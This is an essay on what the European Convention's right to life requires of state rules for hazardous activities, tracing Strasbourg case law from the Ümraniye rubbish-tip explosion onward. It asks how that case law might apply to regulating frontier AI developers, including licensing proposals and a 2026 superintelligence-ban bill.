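# What the right to life requires of rules for hazardous activities, and how frontier AI regulation compares

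## The duty to regulate hazardous activities under the right to life

The European Convention on Human Rights, signed in 1950, is a treaty that commits the member states of the Council of Europe to secure certain rights to everyone within their jurisdiction. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints that a state has failed to do so. Applicants can sue only states, not companies, and a judgment binds the state that loses. Article 2 of the Convention protects the right to life. Since the late 1990s the Court has used it to judge how states handle dangerous activities, including rubbish tips, reservoirs and work with asbestos. In 2004 the Court set out what a state's rules for such activities must cover. Some lawyers and officials now look to the same case law for guidance on artificial intelligence, including the companies that build the most capable AI models. No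 known judgment applies the 2004 requirements to AI, so any comparison is an argument by analogy.

### Three duties under Article 2

The duty to regulate hazardous activities comes from the first sentence of Article 2: "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." The Court reads this sentence as requiring states to take appropriate steps to safeguard lives, as well as to refrain from taking them. Lawyers call such a duty to act a positive obligation. The rest of the article doesn't mention hazardous activities. It forbids intentional killing, except to carry out a death sentence lawfully passed by a court, and excuses deaths from force that was absolutely necessary to defend someone against violence, to make a lawful arrest or stop an escape, or to put down a riot or insurrection.

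The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) divides this positive obligation into a duty to provide a regulatory framework and a duty to take preventive operational measures. It also describes a procedural duty to investigate. The guide is a summary of the case law written by the Court's staff, and it does not bind the judges.

The framework duty requires a state to have laws and an administration that protect life in practice. A state that runs or authorises a dangerous activity must reduce the risk to a reasonable minimum through rules and sufficient control. Damage alone does not prove a breach. The state is responsible for insufficient rules or control, but not for one person's negligence or a chain of unfortunate events. In hospital cases, the Court has added that a gap in the rules breaches the duty only if it worked to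 the detriment of the patient who died.

The operational duty arises once the authorities know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to life. They must then take the steps within their powers that could reasonably be expected to avert it. The Court developed this duty in policing cases, where a criminal endangered an identifiable person, and later applied it to wider groups. It is an obligation of means, so a state that assessed the danger properly and responded sensibly does not breach Article 2 merely because the response failed. The Court also tries to avoid hindsight by asking what the authorities knew at the time.

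After a death, the procedural duty requires an independent official investigation that can lead to criminal penalties if its findings justify them. If a dangerous activity caused the death, the authorities must start the investigation themselves and examine any shortcomings in the regulatory system as well as the immediate cause. The Court reasons that public bodies are often the only ones with enough knowledge to explain what happened. It relaxed this requirement in *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), a case about asbestos in a government-run ship repair yard, because people outside the authorities also knew the circumstances of the death.

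The framework duty matters most when comparing statutes because it concerns the content of the law and how officials apply it, while the operational duty concerns how they respond to a particular warning.

### The rubbish tip at Ümraniye

The leading case on the framework duty, *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), concerned a household waste site. From the early 1970s, four Istanbul districts dumped their rubbish on a slope in Ümraniye, under the responsibility of Istanbul City Council. The nearest built-up area was then about 3.5 kilometres away. Over the years, people built houses without permission closer and closer to the site, until some stood fifty metres from the refuse. The European Court of Human Rights examined the later history in detail because much of the case depended on who had known what.

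In April 1991 Ümraniye District Council, which was preparing to sue the city council and the other districts for damages, asked a court to appoint experts. Their report of 7 May 1991 found that the tip broke national waste regulations published that March. Rotting waste gives off methane, which can explode when it mixes with air, and the experts warned that the site had no means of preventing an explosion. All four councils had the report within three weeks. The Prime Minister's Environment Office urged the local authorities to fix the defects. Three of the councils instead applied to have the report set aside, then let their applications lapse. In August 1992 the mayor of Ümraniye asked a court to close the tip temporarily. The city council opposed him, citing, among other things, its plans to redevelop the site.

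The district council had given notice that dumping would end on 15 May 1993. At about 11 a.m. on 28 April, the methane exploded. The waste slid down the slope and buried about ten houses, killing 39 people. Nine of them were close relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız, who took the case to the European Court of Human Rights.

The Grand Chamber, the Court's largest formation, found failures under each of the three duties. The tip had opened and operated in breach of technical standards, with no coherent system of supervision. The authorities had known of a real and immediate risk since at least 27 May 1991 but had not dealt with it. The investigation was prompt, but the trial did not decide whether anyone was responsible for the deaths and ended in token fines for two mayors.

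### The wording of the list

Later judgments repeat a passage from paragraphs 89 and 90. The Court did not match every phrase in it to a separate failing at Ümraniye, so some of the pairings below are illustrations drawn from the facts.

Under paragraph 89, the state must design the whole framework "to provide effective deterrence against threats to the right to life". The Court took this wording from cases about killings and violence, where deterrence chiefly means criminal law and a police force to enforce it. For a rubbish tip, it means that the people who run and oversee the site must have reason to fear consequences if they neglect it. Turkish criminal law as written seemed adequate because it covered negligent homicide, but the court that tried the mayors applied only the offence of neglecting official duties.

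For dangerous activities, the Court places special emphasis in paragraph 90 on "regulations geared to the special features of the activity in question", above all to the level of the potential risk to life. This suggests a need for rules on the particular hazard, as distinct from a general law of negligence. Turkey had such rules in its 1991 regulations, which required rubbish tips to collect methane through vertical and horizontal drains and either release it under control or burn it for energy. The Court therefore asked whether the rules themselves deserved criticism and whether the authorities had complied with them.

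Under Öneryıldız, the regulations must govern the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of the activity.

- *Licensing.* Turkish regulations let city councils issue permits for tips, but Istanbul City Council was also responsible for this one, so the permit rule put no outsider between the site and its operator.
- *Setting up.* The regulations barred new tips within 1,000 metres of housing, and new housing around the edge of a working tip.
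- *Operation.* The tip went on taking waste for years with no system for drawing off the gas.
- *Security.* The regulations required a fence, and the experts found neither fence nor wall between the refuse and the nearest homes.
- *Supervision.* The Ministry of the Environment had the task of monitoring the tip and, according to experts whom the public prosecutor appointed after the explosion, did not do it effectively.

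The same sentence also requires that the rules "make it compulsory for all those concerned to take practical measures" for the effective protection of people whom the inherent risks might endanger. At Ümraniye the obvious measure was a gas-extraction system, which the Court thought could have worked, if installed in time, without diverting public money excessively. The phrase "all those concerned" is broad, and it might need to be, since the prosecutor's experts divided liability among the city council, the district council, the ministry, the national government (for repeated amnesties for illegal housing) and the inhabitants. The Court rejected the attempt to blame the inhabitants because officials had let them live there undisturbed, taxed them and supplied them with public services.

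The Court singled out the public's right to information among the preventive measures. The Turkish government could not show that anyone had told the people living below the tip about its dangers. The judges added that a warning would not have cleared the state of responsibility without more practical measures.

The last item requires the rules to provide procedures, suited to the technical side of the activity, "for identifying shortcomings in the processes concerned" and errors by the people responsible at different levels. A state can meet every earlier item and still miss this one if nobody has the job of noticing that the system has stopped working. At Ümraniye, the written warning about methane came from a dispute between councils over damages, not from a routine inspection, and no procedure forced anyone to act on it.

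### Why Article 8 cases matter

Much of the Court's law on industrial hazards comes from cases under Article 8, which protects private and family life and the home, rather than Article 2. People who live beside a polluting plant can often show that it has harmed their home life even when they cannot show that it put their lives at risk. In *Brincat*, for instance, the Court applied Article 2 to a worker who had died of a cancer linked to asbestos, and Article 8 to colleagues who had also been exposed but had no life-threatening condition.

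The two sets of duties largely overlap, and the Court applies principles from one to the other. The European Court of Human Rights (2025) guide to environmental case law states that Article 8 rulings on planning and the environment may also apply to the protection of life. The right to information in the Öneryıldız list, for example, came from *Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998), an Article 8 case about toxic emissions from a fertiliser factory. Article 8 cases also give more detail on what officials must do before they approve an activity. The Council of Europe's *Positive obligations under the ECHR and the ESC*, part of a handbook on AI and human rights, draws on these cases to advise that a state should assess the risks before decisions such as granting a licence.

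The overlap with Article 8 is large but not complete. Under Article 8, the Court usually asks whether the state struck a fair balance between the people affected and other interests, such as the economy, so a ruling that a state struck this balance badly does not automatically set a minimum standard for every dangerous activity. Still, it seems fair to expect that the Court would require the same measures to protect lives as it does to protect a quiet home.

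### When Article 2 applies

The European Court of Human Rights held that the duty to safeguard life under Article 2 covers every activity, public or private, that could put lives in danger, and applies all the more to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. Turkey had objected that if the article covered accidents of this kind, merely living near an airport, a nuclear power station or a munitions factory might amount to a violation. The Court replied that it considers how harmful the activity was, how remote the risk was and who created it at a later stage, when it decides whether the state is responsible.

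The category of dangerous activities has grown since then. The environment guide lists a reservoir that flooded part of a town, the secret production of rocket fuel, a plant for dismantling weapons and a private metalworks where employees were exposed to asbestos. *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) was a complaint by older women about heatwaves. The Court placed a state's failure to combat climate change in the same category, but it decided the case under Article 8 and, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, did not rule on Article 2.

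If the applicant is alive and uninjured, the dangerous activity must have posed a "real and imminent" risk to life. The European Court of Human Rights guide explains "real" as serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and "imminent" as close to the applicant in space and time. The Court also asks whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of the danger. It does not hear complaints on behalf of the public at large, so an applicant has to show a personal stake. In climate cases, it has made this requirement especially strict for individuals because nearly everyone could claim to be affected.

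*Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) is the most generous application of these tests so far. It concerned decades of illegal dumping, burying and burning of waste, often by organised crime, in a part of Campania that is home to about 2.9 million people (Sommardal, *A Landmark Judgment*, 2025). Italy objected that no one had proved a causal link between the pollution and any particular applicant's illness, but the Court did not require one. It was enough that the applicants had lived for a long time in municipalities that the state itself had identified as polluted. The state also could not rely on scientific uncertainty about the pollution's precise effects, because investigating them was one of its main duties. Heri (2025) describes this as a risk-based approach to causality. It eases the burden of proof considerably, but in this case it still depended on the state having identified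 which areas were polluted.

### Frontier AI developers

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law defines them differently, often by the computing power used to train a model. The severe harms that concern regulators are mainly AI help in making biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over an AI system. Others consider a wider range of harms. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned of an existential risk to humanity and called for global safeguards, independent checks and agreed limits (Katanich, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*, 2026). The risks his office named included disruption to services, communications and democratic systems (Farge, *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence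 could pose 'existential risk'*). Some of these are not threats to life, so they fall outside Article 2.

Human rights law does not bind companies directly, so the legal question is what a state must make them do. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a duty to regulate the risk that AI could cause human extinction. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious and irreversible harm. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on how probable extinction is. The lack of consensus does not defeat their argument, particularly after *Cannavacciuolo*, but it makes the risk harder to describe as "sufficiently ascertainable" in the Strasbourg sense. Their article covers international human rights law in general,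 of which the Strasbourg tests are only one part. The Council of Europe handbook is more modest: its advice on AI cites paragraph 90 of *Öneryıldız* and tells states to consider whether the businesses involved are adequately overseen. This is guidance from officials, and no court has yet tested it.

For Article 2 to apply to a frontier developer, an applicant would first need to sue a state that is party to the Convention, has jurisdiction over the applicant, and has some power over the developer or the use of its models. This is difficult when the company is based in the United States or China, which are not parties. In 2024 the Court refused to hold thirty-two states answerable to young people in Portugal for the effects of their greenhouse gas emissions there. The applicant would then have to show that building or releasing such models is an activity in which life may be at stake, which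 is probably easier because the category is already broad. Public warnings from scientists and industry leaders would help to show that the authorities knew or ought to have known of the danger. It would be harder to show a real and imminent risk to the applicant personally. A danger to whole populations, at an unknown date and with a disputed probability, is not confined to an identifiable area like the polluted municipalities in Campania, and it resembles the general complaints that the Court rejects. An applicant would not face that obstacle if someone had already died, say in an attack that a model had helped someone prepare, but would still have to connect the death to a gap in the state's rules or controls. What follows assumes, for argument's sake, that an applicant could meet all these conditions.

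## Two readings of the Court's list of requirements

If an applicant clears those hurdles, much depends on how strictly the judges read the Öneryıldız list when they decide whether a state's rules for a dangerous activity are good enough. On a demanding reading, the list sets minimum requirements. A state must have binding rules on every item, and strong rules on some items cannot make up for a missing one. On a deferential reading, the state must protect life effectively, and the list describes what a framework normally contains. A state may provide the same protection in another way, and the judges should intervene only if its framework as a whole fails to do so.

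The deferential reading draws on the margin of appreciation, the latitude the Court gives states in choosing how to meet a Convention duty. National authorities usually know local conditions better than judges in Strasbourg, and they answer to voters for public spending. The margin plainly applies to dangerous activities in some form. The dispute is over whether it covers the contents of the framework or only the particular measures officials take within it.

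### The case for a demanding reading

In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights called the framework a "primary duty" of the state and wrote most of the list in mandatory terms. Regulations "must govern" the five stages from licensing to supervision, "must make it compulsory" for those concerned to take practical measures, and "must also provide for" procedures to find shortcomings. The judges used a softer verb for the public's right to information, which "should" receive particular emphasis. The contrast suggests that they chose their words with some care.

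The Court has since repeated the formula in cases about a mudslide (*Budayeva and Others v. Russia*, 2008), a flood from a reservoir (*Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia*, 2012) and a clinical drug trial (*Traskunova v. Russia*, 2022), so it evidently regards the passage as general law. It also treated the regulatory framework separately when it explained, in paragraph 109, why Turkey was responsible for the deaths. It began with the framework's defects, then turned to the failure to act on known risks.

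The fullest defence of the demanding reading is Xenos's article *Asserting the Right to Life*, published three years after the judgment. Xenos calls the five items from licensing to supervision "compulsory stages", regards them as minimum obligations, and argues that the Court derived them from industry as a whole, not from what went wrong at one site. On this view, the dangers of industry are inherent, so the duty to control them is always present. Officials in charge of industrial safety have to act on their own initiative, from the first studies before a licence until the plant closes, whereas the police may wait until someone reports a threat. The stages also depend on one another, because an authority that never studied the hazard has nothing to tell the neighbours and no standard to inspect against. This interdependence is the strongest part of the argument, because it explains why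 a state could not drop one item and keep the rest.

Xenos also infers from the Grand Chamber's judgment that the framework duty requires rules to be in place long before a danger becomes immediate, and that an immediate danger requires emergency steps as well, such as closing the plant. The test of a "real and immediate risk" comes from *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a policing case. Turkey complained that the lower chamber, which had ruled against it in 2002, had not applied this test properly. But the Grand Chamber left the test out of its general principles on preventing deaths from dangerous activities and mentioned immediacy only when discussing the facts. Xenos's inference seems sound as an account of what a state owes, but it doesn't help unharmed applicants get a case heard, since they must still show a real and imminent risk.

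Xenos goes further than the Court did in places. Xenos requires public officials to administer every stage, which the judgment doesn't. The judgment describes what European states usually do at waste sites, such as keeping them away from housing and building stable embankments. Xenos treats these practices as minimum standards for every member state, whereas the Court relied mainly on Turkey's own regulations.

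Stoyanova (2023), in *Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*, is more cautious about what the Court demands, but collects many cases that states lost because they had no rules on the matter. Ukraine breached Article 2 because it lacked proper rules for deciding whether a patient was capable of consenting to treatment or refusing it. Turkey lacked rules to make hospitals protect the lives of premature babies. In *Fedotova and Others v. Russia* (2021), a case about private and family life, the Court accepted that Russia could choose how to register same-sex couples, but held that offering them no legal framework overstepped its margin. These cases show that a state must sometimes have rules, though it may choose their form. They don't show that those rules must meet every requirement on the Öneryıldız list.

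The European Court of Human Rights guide to environmental case law gives slight support to the same reading. It covers "preventive regulations" under one heading and "specific measures and margin of appreciation" under the next. This suggests that the Court's staff connect the margin with particular measures more than with the framework, although the headings of a staff guide are weak evidence.

### Turkey's objections and the Court's replies

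Before the Grand Chamber, Turkey's lawyers made most of the arguments for deference. They said the lower chamber had taken the unprecedented step of extending Article 2 to every unintentional death. They argued that a state should deal with problems like waste and slums through general policies, and that it owed no preventive measures unless the danger was immediate. They also accused the chamber of blaming the authorities for failing to remove thousands of people from their homes, redevelop a whole settlement and move a tip overnight after it had operated for more than twenty years. They said work on that scale needed money and long planning, and that the Court was not entitled to impose its own view of the best policy.

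The European Court of Human Rights accepted much of this in principle but found that it did not help Turkey. In paragraph 107 the judges agreed that they should not substitute their own view of the best policy for that of the local authorities. They would not impose "an impossible or disproportionate burden", and recognised that authorities must choose between priorities with limited resources. States therefore have a wide margin in "difficult social and technical spheres". But the authorities at Ümraniye already had the power to install the gas-extraction system, and doing so would not have been an excessive burden. On immediacy, the Court replied that the danger had existed long before the experts described it in 1991 and could only have grown while the tip stayed open.

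These replies are weaker than they seem. Because one affordable installation could have made the difference, the Court didn't have to decide what a state must do when the necessary measure is ruinously expensive, or when engineers disagree about what would work. Paragraph 107 also concerns how officials dealt with a known problem at one site. Nothing in it allows a state to leave an element such as supervision out of its rules entirely, so a defender of the demanding reading can accept all of it.

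In paragraph 107, the Court took the rule against impossible burdens from *Osman* and the wide margin from *Hatton and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003), which concerned noise from night flights at Heathrow. People kept awake by aircraft have a weaker claim on public resources than people who live under a slope full of methane. In *Budayeva* the Court added that the difficulty of the authorities' choices counts for more in natural disasters, which nobody controls, than in dangerous human activities. A state that authorises a hazardous industry should therefore expect less latitude than one that faces a mudslide.

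Turkey's lawyers probably damaged their own case by arguing that in earlier negligence cases, including one in which twenty-three people had died in France, the Court had only checked whether a regulatory framework was in place and whether the authorities had complied with it. They wanted to keep the judges from examining what had caused the deaths, but in making this argument they accepted that the judges should check whether a framework existed.

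### Reaching the same end by other means

The Court's approach to failures to act gives better support for deference. When a state interferes with a right, it must usually show a legal basis for what it did. Stoyanova explains that this test cannot work for omissions, because no legislature can write a rule for everything the state leaves undone, and trying to do so would bring every part of people's lives under regulation. The Court instead asks whether the state did what one could reasonably expect. In *Fadeyeva v. Russia* (2005), about pollution from a steel plant, the Court held that a state that has failed to apply a measure in its own law may still fulfil its duty "by other means". The Court is also flexible about the form rules take, and has reviewed decrees and protocols as well as acts of parliament.

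Stoyanova's account of how the judges reason creates a further difficulty for the demanding reading. They first state general principles in the abstract, then turn to the facts to decide whether there was a violation. At the first stage the Court acts rather like a rule-maker for the whole continent. At the second it asks a looser question about what was reasonable, and it rarely specifies which law the state should have passed. Even when the Court finds that rules were missing, the state keeps its discretion over how to fill the gap. The Öneryıldız list appears among the general principles, so its repetition in later judgments shows that the Court stands by it, but not that a state would lose a case solely because it had no licensing requirement.

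*Fernandes de Oliveira v. Portugal* (2019) illustrates the looser approach. A man killed himself while a voluntary patient in a psychiatric hospital, and his mother complained that Portugal had no written guidelines on restraining patients. The Grand Chamber held that this absence did not in itself breach Article 2. A law that authorises detention has to be precise because it protects people from arbitrary power. The framework under Article 2 instead exists to provide the tools for protecting a patient's life, and a state may be able to do this without a written policy on every point.

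The European Court of Human Rights made its clearest concession in paragraph 112 of *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), the asbestos case, where it accepted that a state without the relevant legislation might still meet its positive obligations through practical measures. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of "must govern". The Court still ruled against Malta. According to MaltaToday's *Government left shipyard workers to face asbestos risk since 1970s*, it found that the government had neither legislated nor taken practical measures to ensure that the workers were adequately protected and informed. When the Maltese Government later reported on carrying out the judgment, it cited legislation on asbestos pollution and on exposure at work.

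The concession probably applies most strongly where the state runs the activity itself, as Malta did. A ministry can order its own managers to protect their staff without a new law, but it needs a legal power to order a private company to do the same. A company's voluntary precautions may keep people just as safe for now, but the company can drop them when they become expensive. The Öneryıldız list requires rules that make practical measures compulsory, so voluntary precautions are not enough. This limits how much a government could rely on paragraph 112 to defend a hands-off policy towards private developers of a dangerous technology.

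### Effective functioning and harm

Each side can draw on *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017). The applicant's husband had died some months after a routine nasal operation, and she blamed the hospitals that treated him. The Grand Chamber held that, in cases of alleged medical negligence, the state's substantive duty under Article 2 is limited to regulation. The state must have an effective framework that compels hospitals, public or private, to take appropriate measures to protect patients' lives. If the state has made adequate provision for this, a doctor's error of judgment or poor coordination among staff does not by itself make it responsible.

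In *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes*, the Court added that the duty to regulate, in a broader sense, includes the "effective functioning" of the framework. This favours the demanding reading, because a state has to supervise and enforce its rules as well as enact them. Nobody can therefore judge a state's compliance from its statutes alone. In *Smiljanić v. Croatia* (2021), the Court found a violation because Croatia had failed to enforce its road traffic rules.

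Under the same judgment, a gap in the rules counts only if it worked to the patient's detriment, because the Court examines alleged defects in concrete terms. Portugal had a framework, and the Court saw too little evidence of systemic or structural failure to find a violation on this point, though it found the investigation of the death inadequate.

*Botoyan v. Armenia* (2022) shows how much this can matter. Armenia had no rules separating general surgery from traumatology and orthopaedics, and a doctor without the relevant specialisation operated on a woman who later became disabled. Experts concluded that her complications had no direct link to the doctor's lack of specialisation. The Court therefore found no breach of the duty to regulate, even though the gap in the rules looks serious.

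A defender of the demanding reading could reply that the need for harm affects when a state loses a case, not what it owes. A government might fall short of the *Öneryıldız* list for years before anyone suffers and can prove it. That seems logically right, although a duty that judges enforce only after an accident is weaker in practice. Judges also don't always require a close link between the defective framework and the harm. In *Öneryıldız* it was enough that the framework had "played a part in the sequence of events" that led to the explosion. In *Tunikova and Others v. Russia* (2021), a domestic violence case, Russia offered victims no protection orders, and Stoyanova notes that the Court did not need to review how this gap had affected each applicant.

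It is also unclear how much of the hospital test applies to dangerous industries. Judge Serghides, dissenting in *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes*, objected that the Court had not required proof of a systemic problem in any other field where a serious risk to life triggers the duty. For dangerous activities, Stoyanova finds it fallacious to contrast insufficient rules or control with one person's negligence, as the Court does, because the two can occur together. An employee's mistake that a competent inspector would have caught involves both. In *Traskunova*, the drug-trial case, the woman who died had not received a medical check-up that the trial's protocols required. The Court found a violation and showed no concern about whether a single careless doctor was to blame.

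Anyone comparing statutes has to allow for this. If a law on frontier AI omits one of the listed items, that is a reason to look for weak protection, but it does not establish a breach unless someone can also show what the omission led to.

### Aims and means in *KlimaSeniorinnen*

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the Court repeated the Öneryıldız formula and then wrote a new list for climate change under Article 8. It held that a state's framework needs to:

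- set a timetable for reaching carbon neutrality and a remaining carbon budget for that period, or quantify its future emissions in an equivalent way;
- set intermediate targets and pathways for reducing emissions;
- provide evidence of whether it is meeting the targets;
- keep the targets up to date on the best available evidence;
- act in good time and consistently when it drafts laws and carries them out.

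The European Court of Human Rights gave states a narrow margin in deciding whether to fight climate change and what aims to set, but a wide one in choosing the means, including policies and the use of resources. It justified the narrower margin by the gravity of the threat and the aims states had already accepted in international agreements. It also proceeded on the basis that there were "sufficiently reliable indications" that human activity was changing the climate and seriously threatening human rights, and that states knew this and could do something about it.

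The judges then said that they would assess a state's record as a whole, and that a shortcoming in one respect would not necessarily take it outside its margin of appreciation. This may be the strongest support in the case law for the deferential reading, because the Court applied it to a list that it had just written in firm terms. If a state can miss one item on the climate list and still comply, it is hard to see why missing one on the Öneryıldız list should always put it in breach. But an overall assessment need not be lenient. Switzerland lost because its framework had gaps that the Court called critical, including the lack of a carbon budget or other quantified limit on national emissions, and because it had missed its earlier targets.

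Applying this reasoning elsewhere requires caution. The Court warned that it could not simply transfer its older environmental case law to climate change, and presumably it could not simply transfer its climate reasoning to other hazards either. The distinction between aims and means also requires an aim that states broadly share. Governments can measure greenhouse gases in tonnes and have agreed on a temperature goal, but they have not agreed on a comparable figure for how much risk to life from AI is acceptable. Judges would struggle to derive one from Article 2. At most, they might insist that a state commit itself to reducing serious risks and let it choose how. The duties to provide evidence of compliance and to keep rules up to date would be easier to apply to AI, since neither depends on such a figure.

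### Precaution and the duty to regulate AI

The climate case began from settled science, which AI regulators do not have. Druzin and colleagues argue that states must act even without it. They claim that precaution is a general principle of international law and that the right to life turns it into a positive obligation. They rely on human rights law partly because international courts and committees can already hear complaints under it, whereas another tribunal with jurisdiction over the threat from AI might be hard to find. The obligation, as they describe it, requires a state to keep assessing the risks and to have a legislative and administrative framework. They quote the Öneryıldız formula here, though they acknowledge the margin of appreciation.

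Some of the authorities Druzin and colleagues cite are weaker than they look. One is General Comment No. 36, in which the United Nations Human Rights Committee explains the right to life under a different treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Committee says that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats, but it endorses the precautionary approach specifically for environmental harm. Druzin and colleagues also cite the Committee's decision in *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), which concerned sea-level rise ten to fifteen years ahead, to show that a threat need not be imminent. They don't mention that the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. Their Strasbourg examples, including the Ümraniye tip, do show that a duty can arise before anyone dies. But engineers knew that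 methane explodes, and the Court did not have to decide in those cases what a state owes when experts disagree about whether the danger exists.

The European Court of Human Rights has a mixed record on precaution. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), people who lived near a nuclear power station wanted a court to review the extension of its licence. The Court held that the right to a fair hearing did not apply because they had not shown a danger that was serious, specific and, above all, imminent. Seven judges disagreed, and *Risk Regulation and the European Convention on Human Rights* (Seminara, 2016) quotes their regret that the Court had not reinforced the precautionary principle. Seminara also cites Elisabeth Lambert-Abdelgawad, a French legal scholar, who complained in 2009 that the Court often treated disagreement among scientists as an obstacle to precaution, when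 it should be a reason for it.

The Court has become more receptive since then. It drew on the precautionary principle in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), an Article 8 case about a gold mine that used cyanide, and in *Cannavacciuolo* it refused to let Italy use scientific uncertainty as an excuse. *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020) is the most striking example under Article 2. A student carried out a mass shooting at his school after a police officer had decided not to seize his gun. The Court found no fault in the decision to let him own a gun under Finnish law and accepted that the police could not have foreseen the killings. It still found a violation, because seizing the gun would have been a reasonable precaution. Stoyanova regards this as a new obligation, which the Court created to avoid the limits it had set in the hospital cases. The trend supports the argument about AI, but not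 decisively, because no one doubted that cyanide, toxic waste or guns could kill people.

A second difficulty is that precaution may permit regulation without requiring it. Druzin and colleagues discuss this weaker interpretation, and much of their evidence fits it better than their own. In a dispute over asbestos, for example, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that a government defending a health measure could rely in good faith on the views of a respected minority of scientists. That ruling protects governments that choose to regulate, but it doesn't oblige any government to do so. Druzin and colleagues also rely partly on Judge Weeramantry's 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice to support a stronger version, under which developers would have to understand a product's dangers before the authorities allowed it on the market. Weeramantry reasoned that whoever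 creates a threat usually holds most of the information about it. That describes frontier developers rather well, though a dissent is weak authority for a rule of law.

Seminara makes a related argument that because nuclear tests are run to find out what their effects will be, a state that allows one should answer for failing to take precautions that later turn out to have been necessary. Druzin and colleagues similarly think that designers who go ahead knowing that they cannot predict a system's effects should bear more responsibility. This is an attractive answer to the complaint that nobody yet knows how dangerous advanced AI is. But it remains a scholarly proposal, and it fits poorly with the Court's habit of judging authorities by what they knew, or should have known, at the time.

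John McGinnis, an American law professor, objects that AI's benefits are certain while its existential risks are speculative, and that regulation aimed at those risks should wait until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that international agreements on precaution call for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to achieve the protection, not a weighing of all the benefits against all the harms. They add that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, supports a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a good answer to someone who would do nothing, but it offers much less guidance on how far a state should go. Under paragraph 107, the Strasbourg judges would also consider the burden on the authorities.

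The precaution argument is therefore mainly about whether a state must regulate AI at all. Druzin and colleagues explicitly leave the form of regulation to others. A government could accept their whole argument, pass a modest law and claim that the rest falls within its margin of appreciation.

### Where the readings part

On either reading, a state that does nothing about a grave and known danger is in breach once the danger leads to deaths the state could reasonably have prevented. The readings differ on five questions about states that have done something.

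- *Must every item on the list have a binding rule behind it?* On the demanding reading it must, because the Court said that regulations "must govern" each stage. On the deferential reading a state may use guidance, contracts or its own management of the activity, so long as people are in fact protected.
- *Can strength in one place make up for a gap in another?* A state might have no licensing but inspect very thoroughly. Xenos would object that inspectors need standards and information from the earlier stages. The overall assessment in *KlimaSeniorinnen* suggests that the Court might accept the exchange.
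- *Who has to show that the substitute works?* If the list is a minimum, a state that departs from it should have to explain why its alternative is as good. If the list is only a description, the applicant has to show that the state's choice was unreasonable. For a new technology, where evidence is scarce and companies hold most of it, this could decide the case.
- *Does a greater danger leave the state less choice?* The Court ties the content of the rules to the level of potential risk to life, so even a deferential judge should expect more for a more dangerous activity. It is less clear whether a catastrophic but disputed risk counts as a high one.
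- *What does a gap amount to before anyone has come to harm?* One may call it an unfulfilled duty that nobody can yet enforce, or say that the state is still within its margin. The choice affects what a legislature should do now, even though neither answer would win an applicant a judgment.

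## Four approaches to regulating frontier AI developers

Legislatures have to regulate frontier AI before they can know which gaps in their rules might lead to deaths. Lawmakers, campaigners and companies have proposed four broad approaches. Under prior authorisation, a public body must approve a model before a company may build or release it. Transparency laws require developers to report incidents and to publish a safety framework, which states how they will assess and limit severe risks. Statutory safety duties require developers to control those risks and allow a regulator to intervene. Liability rules let developers choose their own precautions but make them pay for the harm they cause. Most bills combine elements of more than one approach.

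Few of these rules bind states that are party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The EU AI Act does, because all twenty-seven EU members are parties, and a British bill would if Parliament passed it. The United States and Australia are not parties, so their laws and proposals can neither satisfy nor breach Article 2 and are relevant only as models of what a Convention state could enact.

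### Prior authorisation

Supporters of prior authorisation want frontier developers to need a public body's approval, as aircraft makers, drug companies and nuclear operators do before they put a product or plant into use. The idea entered the AI debate in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discussed licences as one way to make developers meet safety standards, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a federal licensing regime. Two campaign groups backed a tiered version of that regime in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, arguing that it would address present harms as well as possible catastrophes.

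The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), a current bill, would make the idea American law. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled it on 23 September 2026. According to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (individual calculations). The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). The department's secretary could change the threshold as the technology advances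 (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, and no charter would cover it. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from before the bill's introduction, applied the ban to systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Stan describes the later text as covering systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also include systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The change matters because the earlier wording, read broadly, might have banned models already on sale.

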